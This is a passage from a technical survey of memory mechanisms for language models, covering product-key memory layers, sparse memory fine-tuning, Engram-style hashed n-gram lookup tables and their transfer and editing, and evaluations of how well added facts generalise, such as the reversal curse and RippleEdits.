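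The same entries were much less useful when the system treated the store as another module and a trained network set its weight. They added about one point on three benchmarks, compared with about eight when the system copied the answer. The network had been trained while the store was empty or nearly empty, so it had learned to ignore the store. Copying becomes riskier as the store grows, because the system picks a single entry for each question and every new entry is another chance to pick the wrong one. The researchers therefore recommend the store for targeted corrections rather than for very large collections of facts.

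## Large memory layers searched with product keys

A memory layer starts with random keys and values and learns its contents in training, as a feed-forward layer does, whereas a store like KBLaM's contains facts already written as triples. The layer can have millions of slots, but for each token it reads only the few whose keys match best, so it can be made much larger with little extra arithmetic per token.

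Finding those few slots is difficult with ordinary keys because the model has to compare every token with every key. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) found that a small transformer with ordinary keys slowed from 35,000 words per second with 16,384 slots to 1,200 with about a million. With the product keys they proposed, the speed stayed near 36,000 at every size.

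### Finding 16 slots among 16,384

A product key has two halves, each taken from its own list. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) used two lists of 128 half-keys in memory layers for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Pairing every half-key in one list with every one in the other gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 keys, one per memory slot, but the model stores only 256 half-keys.

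Let *c*ᵢ be a half-key from the first list and *c*′ⱼ one from the second. For a hidden state *h*, the search takes five steps:

1. Compute a query *q* = *W*_q *h* and split it into two halves, *q*₁ and *q*₂.
2. Score the half-keys in each list: *a*ᵢ = *q*₁·*c*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ = *q*₂·*c*′ⱼ.
3. Keep the 16 best half-keys from each list, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 candidate pairs.
4. Score each pair as *s*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ and keep the best 16.
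5. Turn these 16 scores into weights *p*ᵢⱼ with softmax and add up the values: *r* = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢⱼ.

The sum in step 4 equals the dot product of the whole query with the whole key, so the scores are exact. The search also always finds the 16 best slots. If *c*ᵢ is not among the 16 best in its list, then 16 other half-keys score higher when paired with the same *c*′ⱼ, so the pair (*i*, *j*) can't be in the top 16 overall.

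For *N* slots, each list needs √*N* half-keys, so searching a million slots takes about 2,000 half-length comparisons. The disadvantage is that keys can't change independently. In the Qwen layers, 128 slots share each half-key, so changing one half-key changes the keys of all 128.

Each layer runs the search four times, with separate queries and half-keys but the same values, so a token reads up to 64 slots. The layer then computes *W*_o(*r* ⊙ Swish(*W*_g *h*)), where the hidden state *h* gates the search result *r* and can strengthen or suppress parts of it.

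### Slots that no token reads

Training changes a value only when a token reads it, so a slot that no query reaches keeps its random initial value. When Lample and colleagues gave a six-layer transformer a million slots, it read only 25.8% of them on the test text. They then applied batch normalisation to the queries, which gives each entry of the query a similar average and spread across a batch. This scattered the queries more widely over the randomly placed keys. Usage rose to 80.3%, and perplexity (lower is better) fell from 19.8 to 18.0.

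Product keys also help the model use more of its memory slots. With about 147,000 slots, the model used 99.6% of them with product keys and 10.1% with ordinary keys, probably because many slots share each half-key, so every half-key gets frequent training.

A memory has to be fairly large to improve on the feed-forward layer it replaces. With 16,384 slots, the six-layer model did about as well as it did with that layer. With 262,144 slots, a 12-layer model reached a perplexity of 15.6, better than the 16.0 of a 24-layer model without a memory, and ran almost twice as fast.

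Researchers are still working on how to train the slots. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a product-key memory that keeps updating its keys and values while the model is in use, with a separate loss for the keys.

### Adding a memory to BERT

In *Large Product Key Memory for Pretrained Language Models*, Kim and Jung (2020) put two memories of 262,144 slots each into BERT-base. They first used the memories to replace the feed-forward layers at depths 4 and 8 and trained the whole model from scratch. This model predicted hidden words better than BERT but was no better after fine-tuning on other tasks.

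Only 2.2% of the slots in layer 4 were ever the best match for a token. The usual measure did not show this problem, because almost every slot was among the 32 best matches for some token. The slots that were never the best match had little influence on the output, so they received little training while the rest of the model kept changing. Their values went out of date, which made later tokens even less likely to use them. Kim and Jung call this catastrophic drift.

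They made two changes, starting from an already pretrained BERT and adding the memory's output to the feed-forward layer's output instead of replacing that layer. The table compares the versions by perplexity on hidden words in old books, F1 on SQuAD, and average score across the GLUE tasks.

| Model | Slots ever ranked first, layer 4 | Perplexity | F1 | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, trained twice as long | no memory | 5.88 | 90.1 | 84.0 |
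| Memory replaces layer, from scratch | 2.2% | 5.53 | 89.1 | 83.8 |
| Memory beside layer, from scratch | 75.0% | 5.45 | 89.4 | 84.1 |
| Memory replaces layer, pretrained start | 97.4% | 5.22 | 90.6 | 85.0 |
| Memory beside layer, pretrained start | 98.2% | 5.14 | 90.8 | 85.3 |

The first row is the fair baseline for the last two because all three models had a second round of pretraining. Most of the improvement came from starting with pretrained weights, and keeping the feed-forward layer added a little more. The best version matched BERT-large on GLUE while running 38% faster. However, Kim and Jung trained all of BERT's weights along with the memory, so the design didn't protect old knowledge. They also didn't test recall of facts.

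### Billions of memory parameters

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta (2024) tested much larger memories and measured factual knowledge directly. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, they pretrained models of 134 million to 8 billion parameters with up to 64 million memory slots, or 128 billion memory parameters. Their main design, Memory+, replaces three feed-forward layers with memory layers that share one set of slots.

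The table gives results for a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Scores are exact match for Natural Questions and F1 for TriviaQA. The mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only one expert per layer.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ("dense") model | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
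| Memory+, 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory+, 4 million slots | 9.8 billion | 14.4 | 51.2 |
| Memory+, 16 million slots | 35.6 billion | 20.1 | 58.7 |
| Memory+, 64 million slots | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

Adding a million memory slots raised the TriviaQA score by ten points with almost no extra computation. The model with the largest memory nearly matched Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, although Llama's training used ten times as much computation and twice as much text. But the memory model has about 20 times as many parameters as Llama, so memory layers save computation but need more storage.

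The gains were smaller with an 8-billion-parameter base and 16 million slots. After a trillion tokens, the memory raised scores on Natural Questions from 25.2 to 27.1, TriviaQA from 63.6 to 68.2 and MMLU from 59.7 to 63.0. The score on one of two programming tests fell by two points. After 200 billion tokens, the gains had been larger on TriviaQA and MMLU but smaller on Natural Questions, at 0.8 points. Berges and colleagues suggest, based on the larger early gains, that memory helps a model learn facts faster.

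Replacing more than three feed-forward layers made the models worse. The lookup was also hard to run efficiently, because its speed depends on how fast values can be fetched from GPU memory. Custom code made it six times faster than the standard implementation, but Berges and colleagues say that using it in large-scale production would still need substantial engineering.

#### A stronger mixture of experts

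The mixture-of-experts model in that comparison was a weak baseline. It had only four experts per layer, and Berges and colleagues used one method to assign tokens to experts in training and another in testing. *UltraMemV2* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared Memory+ with a model that has 64 experts and uses eight for each token. With computation and parameters matched, the mixture of experts averaged 54.6 on nine benchmarks, compared with 52.8 for Memory+.

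ByteDance's own design scored 54.4. It keeps every feed-forward layer and puts a memory beside each one. It also gives each slot a second vector, whose dot product with the hidden state scales the slot's value. With the feed-forward layers in place, test scores kept rising as the number of memory layers increased from 2 to 20, even though the total number of values read stayed the same.

Those nine benchmarks mostly test common sense and school science, so they are a poor measure of how well a model recalls rare facts. ByteDance's internal tests are more relevant. With 60 billion parameters in each model, UltraMemV2 scored 80.3 on a set of knowledge benchmarks and the company's mixture of experts scored 79.1. On a harder set, both scored 35.6. A memory layer may therefore still have a small advantage on facts, but a much smaller one than in Berges and colleagues' table.

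### Training only the slots that new text uses

The contents of all these memories were learned in pretraining. Updating a memory later by training every slot used for a new text still causes forgetting, even though each token uses very few slots. Some of those slots help with grammar or general topics, so the model needs them for other text too.

Sparse memory fine-tuning avoids changing them. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, rank the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words typical of one document:

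score(*i*) = [*c*(*i*) / Σ *c*(*j*)] × log[(*B* + 1) / (*n*(*i*) + 1)]

Here *c*(*i*) is the number of times the current batch reads slot *i*, and the sum covers all slots. *B* is the number of background batches, taken from ordinary pretraining text, and *n*(*i*) is how many of them read slot *i* at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches. If a slot receives 1% of the current reads and is read in nine background batches, its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or 0.046. A slot that receives 2% of the current reads but is read in every background batch scores zero.

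Each training step updates only the values of the *t* highest-scoring slots, while the keys and the rest of the model stay frozen. Every slot still contributes to the output as usual.

Lin and colleagues tested this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million slots in the middle layer. They turned 1,000 TriviaQA questions into statements and trained the model on one fact at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of that fact and setting *t* to 500. All three methods learned the facts well, with F1 above 0.7. The table shows how much of its score each method lost on Natural Questions, which was not part of the training.

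| Method | Fall in Natural Questions F1 |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The ordinary model's F1 on Natural Questions started at only about 0.14, so these are large percentages of a small score. The methods also used different optimisers, the rules for updating weights to reduce errors. Sparse fine-tuning forgot least with plain gradient descent (SGD), while LoRA and full fine-tuning learned more with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. With SGD, LoRA's Natural Questions score fell only to 0.09, but it learned less, reaching an F1 of 0.58 on the new facts. Sparse fine-tuning also forgot less than the others when all three used AdamW, so the optimiser doesn't explain the whole difference.

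The choice of which slots to update matters as well as the architecture. Fine-tuning all the weights of the memory model caused severe forgetting. Choosing slots by raw counts, without the background term, caused more forgetting than TF-IDF, and when *t* was reduced to 50, the model also learned less. In a second test, on 1,824 Wikipedia passages, LoRA and full fine-tuning matched the sparse method on learning but again caused more forgetting.

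A fact is spread over many slots, even in a memory with a million of them. Lin and colleagues counted the slots that the model reads for every paraphrase of a fact and also for the question about it, and usually found 100 to 500. For a swimmer's four-year ban there were 477, though training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. For the first US-born winner of golf's British Open there were 193, and a correct answer required training 100 slots.

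At 500 slots per fact, learning 1,000 facts could change up to half of the million slots. The experiment doesn't show how much of the earlier material the model would retain after learning 100,000 facts.

### Fitting memory layers to an existing model

Unlike most available models, Lin and colleagues' model had a memory from the start of pretraining. Gupta and colleagues wanted to know whether the method would work with memories added afterwards. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues had already tried this in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), replacing three of Qwen's feed-forward layers with untrained memories. This damaged the model, so they trained the memories on general conversations to restore its fluency, a stage they call healing. The model then learned TriviaQA questions faster with sparse fine-tuning than with full fine-tuning, but they report the results only as training curves.

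The May 2026 study, by the same four researchers, also tried keeping the feed-forward layer:

output = FF(*h*) + *α* × mem(*h*)

The scale *α* starts at 0.01, so the new memory hardly affects the model at first. Gupta and colleagues put memories at layers 6, 12 and 18 and trained them on 50,000 assistant responses. They then trained on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a four-option medical exam, changing the values of at most 512 slots per layer at each step.

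They compared TF-IDF with a second selection score based on KL divergence:

score(*i*) = *p*(*i*) log[*p*(*i*) / *p*₀(*i*)]

where *p*(*i*) is the slot's share of reads in the current batch and *p*₀(*i*) is its share in background text. For the background, TF-IDF counts the batches that read a slot, whereas this score uses the total number of times they read it. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MedMCQA questions, and perplexity on Wikipedia text and TriviaQA accuracy as checks for forgetting.

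| Method | MedMCQA | Perplexity | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces layer, KL | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Memory beside layer, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Memory beside layer, KL | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Memory beside layer, KL, *α* trained | 37.8% | 13.1 | 22.3% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

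Replacing the feed-forward layers was the worst choice, as it had been in BERT. Each memory had only 16,384 slots, a size that had not helped Lample and colleagues even when they trained the whole model with it. Keeping the feed-forward layers prevented nearly all of the forgetting, but the model also learned less. The KL version gained 2.5 points on the exam, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. With TF-IDF, the rule that had worked for Lin and colleagues, the model gained almost nothing unless *α* was also trainable.

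The memories also add about 10% to the model's size permanently, whereas LoRA weights can merge into the original matrices.

It isn't clear that sparse training is what protected the old knowledge. Gupta and colleagues tested only one LoRA configuration, and a LoRA trained more gently might also have gained 2.5 points with little forgetting. Lin and colleagues varied LoRA's rank, scale and learning rate, and sparse fine-tuning still combined learning and retention better than LoRA did. The case for sparse updates is therefore fairly strong for a model pretrained with a large memory, but much weaker for a small memory added after pretraining.

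## Lookup tables indexed by short token sequences

A product-key memory compares the hidden state with learned keys to choose which slots to read. Engram, from Peking University and the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, skips this search and uses the last two or three tokens to determine which rows of a large table the model reads.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary transformers waste early layers on recognising familiar phrases. It cites an earlier analysis of "Diana, Princess of Wales", in which the hidden state at "Wales" represented a country in the first two layers, a royal title by layer 4, and Diana only at layer 6. This process is part of the enrichment at a subject's last token, and a table could supply the result in a single lookup.

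### From "New York City" to a gated vector

Suppose a model has just read "New York City", with one token per word. At "City", Engram takes six steps:

1. It merges equivalent tokens. A tokeniser has separate tokens for "City", "city" and the same words with a space in front, and Engram gives them all one number. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens to 99,000.
2. It forms the two-token and three-token sequences that end at the current token, "york city" and "new york city".
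3. It applies eight hash functions to each sequence. A hash function is fixed arithmetic that turns the token numbers into a row number. Each function has its own table, so the model fetches 16 rows.
4. It joins the rows into one vector *e*. In the main experiment, each row has 80 numbers and *e* has 1,280.
5. It computes a key *k* = *W*ₖ*e* and a value *v* = *W*ᵥ*e*, and compares the key with the hidden state *h* to set a gate *α* between 0 and 1.
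6. It multiplies *v* by *α*, mixes in the results from a few earlier tokens, and adds the total to the hidden state.

The gate is

*α* = σ(RMSNorm(*h*)·RMSNorm(*k*)/√*d*)

where *d* is the length of the hidden state. RMSNorm rescales a vector so that the average square of its entries is 1, which gives the vector a length of √*d*. Ignoring RMSNorm's learned weights, the gate therefore equals σ(√*d* cos *θ*), where *θ* is the angle between *h* and *k*. With *d* = 2,560, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, a cosine of 0 gives 0.5, and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07. A slight tilt is enough to open or close it.

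The gate is necessary because the rows don't depend on the rest of the sentence. "York City" retrieves the same eight two-token rows in "York City won again", about the English football club, as it does in "New York City". The hidden state differs between the two contexts, so the model can use the vector in one and suppress it in the other. But the gate scales the whole vector and can't pick out the part that concerns football.

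Unrelated phrases also share rows. There are nearly 10 billion possible pairs of merged tokens, and each table in the main experiment has about 2.3 million rows, or one row for every 4,300 pairs. Most of these pairs never occur in real text, and two pairs that share a row in one table will almost never share a row in all eight. The model therefore stores what it has learned about a phrase in the combination of rows.

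The rows are learned in pretraining, along with the rest of the model. Nobody writes facts into them, and a single row can't be read as a fact. The rows for "new york city" are more like ERNIE's entity vectors, because the model uses the same numbers for every question about the city. Engram doesn't need an entity linker, but "new york city", "NYC" and "the Big Apple" all lead to different rows.

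### A table in place of some experts

A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its experts unused for each token. Cheng and colleagues tested how many of these spare parameters should go into a lookup table instead. They kept the total parameter count and the computation per token fixed, removing experts to make room for table rows.

At both model sizes tested, the loss was lowest with 20–25% of the spare parameters in the table. For models with 9.9 billion parameters, it fell from 1.7248 without a table to 1.7109, a 1.4% reduction in perplexity. Models with about 60% in the table did roughly as well as those with none. At both sizes, the model had about ten times as many parameters in total as it used per token, so the optimum might be different at another ratio.

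They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens. Engram-27B and Engram-40B both have 55 selectable experts per layer instead of 72. Engram-27B has a table of 5.7 billion parameters, and Engram-40B has one of 18.5 billion.

| Test | Experts only, 27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, broad knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH, competition problems | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
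| CCPM, classical Chinese poetry | 79.6 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| TriviaQA, quiz questions | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA, facts about often obscure subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

The abstract reports a 3.4-point gain on MMLU, but the results show a gain of 3.0. The 3.4 figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.

Engram-27B gained five points on reasoning but only 0.2 on PopQA, which is surprising for a design meant to store knowledge. One likely reason is that both 27B models have the same number of parameters, so they should have similar room for facts. The extra 12.8 billion table parameters in Engram-40B raised the PopQA score by 1.8 points.

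The improvement in reasoning is consistent with the idea that the table reduces the work done by the early layers. Hidden states after layer 5 of Engram-27B were most similar to those after about layer 12 of the model without a table. The table's placement matters for the same reason. In a 12-layer model, a single table worked best at layer 2, after one round of attention had given the gate some context, and was less useful in later layers. Splitting the same table between layers 2 and 6 worked slightly better.

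### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues set the table's output to zero and reran the benchmarks to see what a trained model uses the table for. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, converted the results into the share of the score lost on each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 56–71% |
| Mathematics and step-by-step problems | 33–64% |
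| Programming | 24–42% |
| Reasoning that needs background knowledge | 22–28% |
| Common sense | 15–19% |
| Understanding a supplied text | 7–19% |

Cheng and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge. Removing the table from Engram-27B lowered its TriviaQA score by 71%, but the model trained without one scored only 4% lower than the intact Engram-27B. A model trained without a table evidently learns most of the same facts in its other weights. The removal test therefore measures how much the finished model depends on its table, not how much knowledge the table added.

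Without the table, the model could also fail to recall facts stored in its other parts. For example, it might not retrieve what its later layers store about Diana if the table no longer helps it recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales". The MATH score fell by 64%, more than the scores on some factual tests, although MATH problems need little knowledge of names and dates. Cheng and colleagues warn that a model run without a part it was trained with may fail unpredictably on complex tasks.

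### Obscure names in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek put a much larger version into a model it released in September 2026. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in its tables. It adds four-token sequences to the original two lengths, so the sum is

2 modules × 3 sequence lengths × 8 hashes × 16 million rows × 256 numbers ≈ 196.6 billion.

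The tables hold about a quarter of the parameters, close to the share that worked best in the small models. The model looks up only 48 rows, or 12,288 numbers, for each token.

In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that setting these tables to zero lowered the model's PopQA accuracy from 52.4% to about 15.6%. The model still gave well-formed answers, but their facts were wrong. This result has the same weakness as the earlier switch-off test.

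A milder change gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues compressed the rows to about one bit per number, which keeps their rough direction but loses detail. PopQA accuracy fell by 3.9 points overall, by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 for the most popular quarter. When they used the compressed rows only to compute the gates, accuracy didn't fall. The loss therefore came from the values, which suggests they carry detailed information about obscure subjects.

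The compressed model answered "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" with Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. One of the module's gates had a value of 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The two-token rows for "The" appeared about half a million times in a sample of 115 million tokens, while those for the rest of the title appeared at most 15 times. Across 4,000 questions, rows with more than 1,000 appearances in the sample served 32% of the first module's two-token lookups but accounted for under 4% of those lookups' estimated importance to the module's output.

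The gate also depends on context. For "a good", one row's gate energy (the sum of the squared gates) was 57 times higher in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason".

### Memory outside the GPU

The table slows the model only slightly because its row numbers depend only on the input tokens. A server can compute them as soon as it has the tokens, then copy the rows from main memory while the GPU computes the first layer. When Cheng and colleagues added a 100-billion-parameter table to a 4-billion-parameter model, its speed fell by 1.9%, from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second. An 8-billion-parameter model slowed by 2.8%. A product-key memory can't start fetching rows this early because its search needs the hidden state.

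On December 4, *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) introduced Alibaba's Qwen4-35B, which also has a lookup table. According to Kellogg, the table has 20.5 billion parameters in rows of 128 numbers, which works out to about 160 million rows. The model reads 16 rows per token. Qwen's page for the model lists 57 billion parameters, which roughly matches 35 billion in the main network, 20.5 billion in the table and 2 billion in a module that drafts several tokens ahead. At 16 bits per number, the table takes up about 41 GB, but each token needs only 4 KB of it.

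Some models do not benefit from these tables. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models that learned to keep their gates nearly closed. Removing the table made the larger one, Logos, very slightly better, so the developers released both without it, which saved 3.55 GB in Logos. They attribute the lack of benefit to the first two layers, which already combine up to four neighbouring tokens before the table's first output arrives. For the next version, they still plan a 50-billion-parameter table, stored outside the GPU and intended for rare facts.

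### Letting context choose the row

Engram's gate can suppress a vector that doesn't fit the sentence, but can't replace the vector with a better one. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) addresses this by giving each token several slots. The current token selects a row of slots, and the hidden state selects which slots in that row to read. The model can then read different slots for "Python" in a text about programming and a text about snakes. Tokens with similar meanings, such as "cat" and "cats", can share a row, which leaves room for more slots per row.

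MoME adds the result to the values in attention. Li and colleagues tested it on a model with 135 million parameters and measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text. Adding 151 million parameters as a simple two-token table lowered this from 0.8785 to 0.8636, and adding them as MoME instead lowered it to 0.8611. MoME's additional improvement is about a sixth of the simple table's, but larger than the variation between runs. Its advantage over a full Engram could be smaller, since Engram also uses three-token sequences. Li and colleagues also got better results by combining MoME with the two-token table.

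*Lngram v2* (Zheng, Wen et al., 2026) builds the whole address from hidden states, so its memory also works for images, which have no text tokens. The tested version multiplies each hidden state by a learned matrix to get 128 groups of four numbers. It records only whether each number is positive, which gives each group one of 16 codes. Sequences of two or three codes from neighbouring positions identify the rows. A group has only 16² + 16³ = 4,352 possible sequences, so each can have its own row. The model reads the 128 results through attention, with an extra empty entry that lets it ignore them.

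The table compares Lngram v2 with other additions to a vision-language model of about 2 billion parameters. OCRBench tests reading text in images, MM-Vet tests a mixture of visual skills, and MathVista tests mathematics with pictures. The first and last rows are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Addition | OCRBench | MM-Vet | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 37.4 | 50.2 |
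| Product-key memory | 65.4 | 39.2 | 49.1 |
| Sparse feed-forward layer of the same size | 64.3 | 32.5 | 51.9 |
| Lngram v2 | 66.5 | 39.0 | 50.6 |

Lngram v2 improved on the original model in all three tests, but the gain on MathVista is smaller than the variation between runs. The tests are also weak evidence of whether it helps a model recall facts. Its addresses have some recognisable meaning. For example, one code raised the chance that giraffes were relevant from 2.4% to 21.7%. However, a server can't fetch rows until it has computed the hidden state, so Lngram v2 can't start fetching them as early as Engram does.

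### Moving a table to another model

A table trained with one model might be useless to another, because each model represents information in its own way. Sina's *借来的记忆* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "borrowed memory", describes a test of this. The researchers trained a table with one model, froze the table and attached it to a second model. They kept both models frozen during the transfer and trained only a small reader, which turns the table's rows into something the second model can use.

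Different models split text into different tokens, so token IDs can't index a table shared between models. The researchers instead converted the tokens back into text, standardised it and hashed sequences of whole words.

Among the Pythia, Qwen3.5 and TinyLlama models, all nine pairings lowered perplexity, by 1.6% to 15.7%. Similarity between the models didn't predict success. Two Pythia models with quite similar hidden states gave the smallest gain, while a Pythia and a TinyLlama model with almost no measured similarity lowered perplexity by 10.6%.

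Lower perplexity alone is weak evidence that knowledge moved with the lookup table, because training any added module on text could lower perplexity. The next table gives average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks after moving a lookup table from LLaMA-2-7B to Mistral-7B.

| Addition to Mistral-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Table with LLaMA's own reader, in one layer | 33.5 |
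| Table with a new reader, in two layers | 38.5 |
| Feed-forward module of the same size as the reader setup | 34.5 |
| Table with shuffled addresses | 32.5 |

The feed-forward module added 2.4 points and the table added 6.4, so about four points probably came from the table's contents. Shuffling the addresses removed nearly all of the table's gain, as expected if the match between phrases and rows matters. The feed-forward module predicted ordinary text better, with a perplexity of 7.4 compared with 8.7 for the table, which confirms that perplexity is a poor guide here.

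The borrowed table lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 0.2 to 0.8 points for all four sizes of receiving model. The table may strengthen familiar associations even when they are false.

### Editing a table

The rows are indexed by short token sequences, so an operator can calculate exactly which rows a sentence uses and train only those rows on a new fact. This change also affects other texts that contain the same sequences, and it may not carry over to the same question in different words. In Kellogg's example, a warehouse now sends returns to Dock 3. "Which dock handles returns?" and "Where should I send a return?" have the same answer but share no two-token sequence.

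Kellogg describes a study that tried to solve this by training on several wordings and changing only the rows that many of them shared. A second study, on continual learning, found that updating only the table preserved more of a model's mathematical and coding ability than LoRA did, but taught it less of the new material. Gupta and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added small product-key memories to Qwen.

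Sharing rows across wordings works best if the wordings use the same name for the subject. An edit trained only on sentences containing "New York City" would leave the rows for "NYC" almost unchanged, so the training text also has to include the subject's other names.

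## Whether the model can use the added facts

A model that can answer a question in only one wording has not fully learned the fact. A single accuracy score can hide this failure, especially when the test questions resemble the training text. Suppose a developer adds to a model the invented fact that Odile Marsh coaches Azerbaijan's chess team. Four questions then test different abilities.

| Test | Question | Correct answer |
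|---|---|---|
| Rewording | What is Odile Marsh's job? | Coach of Azerbaijan's chess team |
| Reversal | Who coaches Azerbaijan's chess team? | Odile Marsh |
| Combination | What is the capital of the country whose chess team Odile Marsh coaches? | Baku |
| Other facts | What is the capital of Georgia? | Tbilisi, as before |

### Rewording

An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2023, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details in six sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

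| Biographies in pretraining | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

The model in the first row could recite the biographies almost perfectly, so it had stored the facts, but it couldn't use them to answer questions. A larger model did no better, even after 1,350 passes through the text.

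To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict each detail from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier could rarely predict the employer until the token just before it. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person's name. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right before any details appeared. If every text about Odile Marsh gives her birthplace before her job, a model may need the birthplace to recall the job.

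Questions in the training text also help. When the researchers included questions about half of the people in pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

Varied text is still important for larger models. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model devised its own ways of studying a set of documents and generated training text from them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this text scored 66% on a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia. The reported relative gain of 313% implies that ordinary fine-tuning on the documents scored about 16%.

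### Reversal

Paraphrases don't help with reversed questions if they all put the name and the description in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 wordings of each fact. In one group of facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", and in another the description came first.

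When the question followed the training order, the model answered correctly 50.0% of the time for the first group and 96.7% for the second. When the question reversed the order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%. For the first group, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given a parent it had named, it identified the celebrity 33% of the time. Training to protect people's privacy may have lowered the 33% figure, though Llama models without that training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

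Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the invented-celebrity test with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fine-tuning again gave almost no correct reversals, but the model got nearly all of them right with the training text in its prompt. The researchers then had a model write rewordings, reversals and other inferences from the text. Adding these to the fine-tuning data worked about as well as putting the training text in the prompt.

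Fine-tuning alone sometimes helped with reversals when the facts were part of a larger body of connected knowledge. Real facts are often connected in this way, which may partly explain why newer models do better than the early experiments suggest. Calderon and colleagues found that recent models still had more trouble answering reversed questions than direct ones, but were equally good at recognising the answers to both among several options. The models therefore seem to have stored these Wikipedia facts but have trouble recalling them when the question is reversed.

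Other researchers have changed the training itself. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both forward and reverse order, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the fine-tuning data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate on such tasks from near zero to 50%.

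These remedies may work by storing the fact twice. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that improve reversals and found little evidence that a single representation serves both directions. Reversals worked only if training also required the model to predict the name that normally came first. A developer should therefore include sentences that end with "Odile Marsh" as well as sentences that begin with her name, and plan for the fact that each direction may take up space.

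### Combination with other facts

If a model learns that Prince has a new sibling, its answer to "What are the professions of Prince's siblings?" should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of such consequences, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They counted only edits that had succeeded on the fact itself, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit.

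The table shows average accuracy for GPT-2 XL. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a separate network to convert a correction's gradients into an edit.

| Consequence tested | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically, such as a new sibling's own siblings | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| The new fact, followed by a fact about its object | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
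| A fact that leads to the subject, followed by the new fact | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |

The edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. Putting the new fact in the prompt usually worked better than editing the weights. On made-up changes to randomly chosen facts, LLaMA-7B averaged 48.7% across the benchmark's six tests after a ROME edit and 82.5% with the fact in its prompt. The question sets were not identical, because the two methods succeeded on different edits, but the gap is large.

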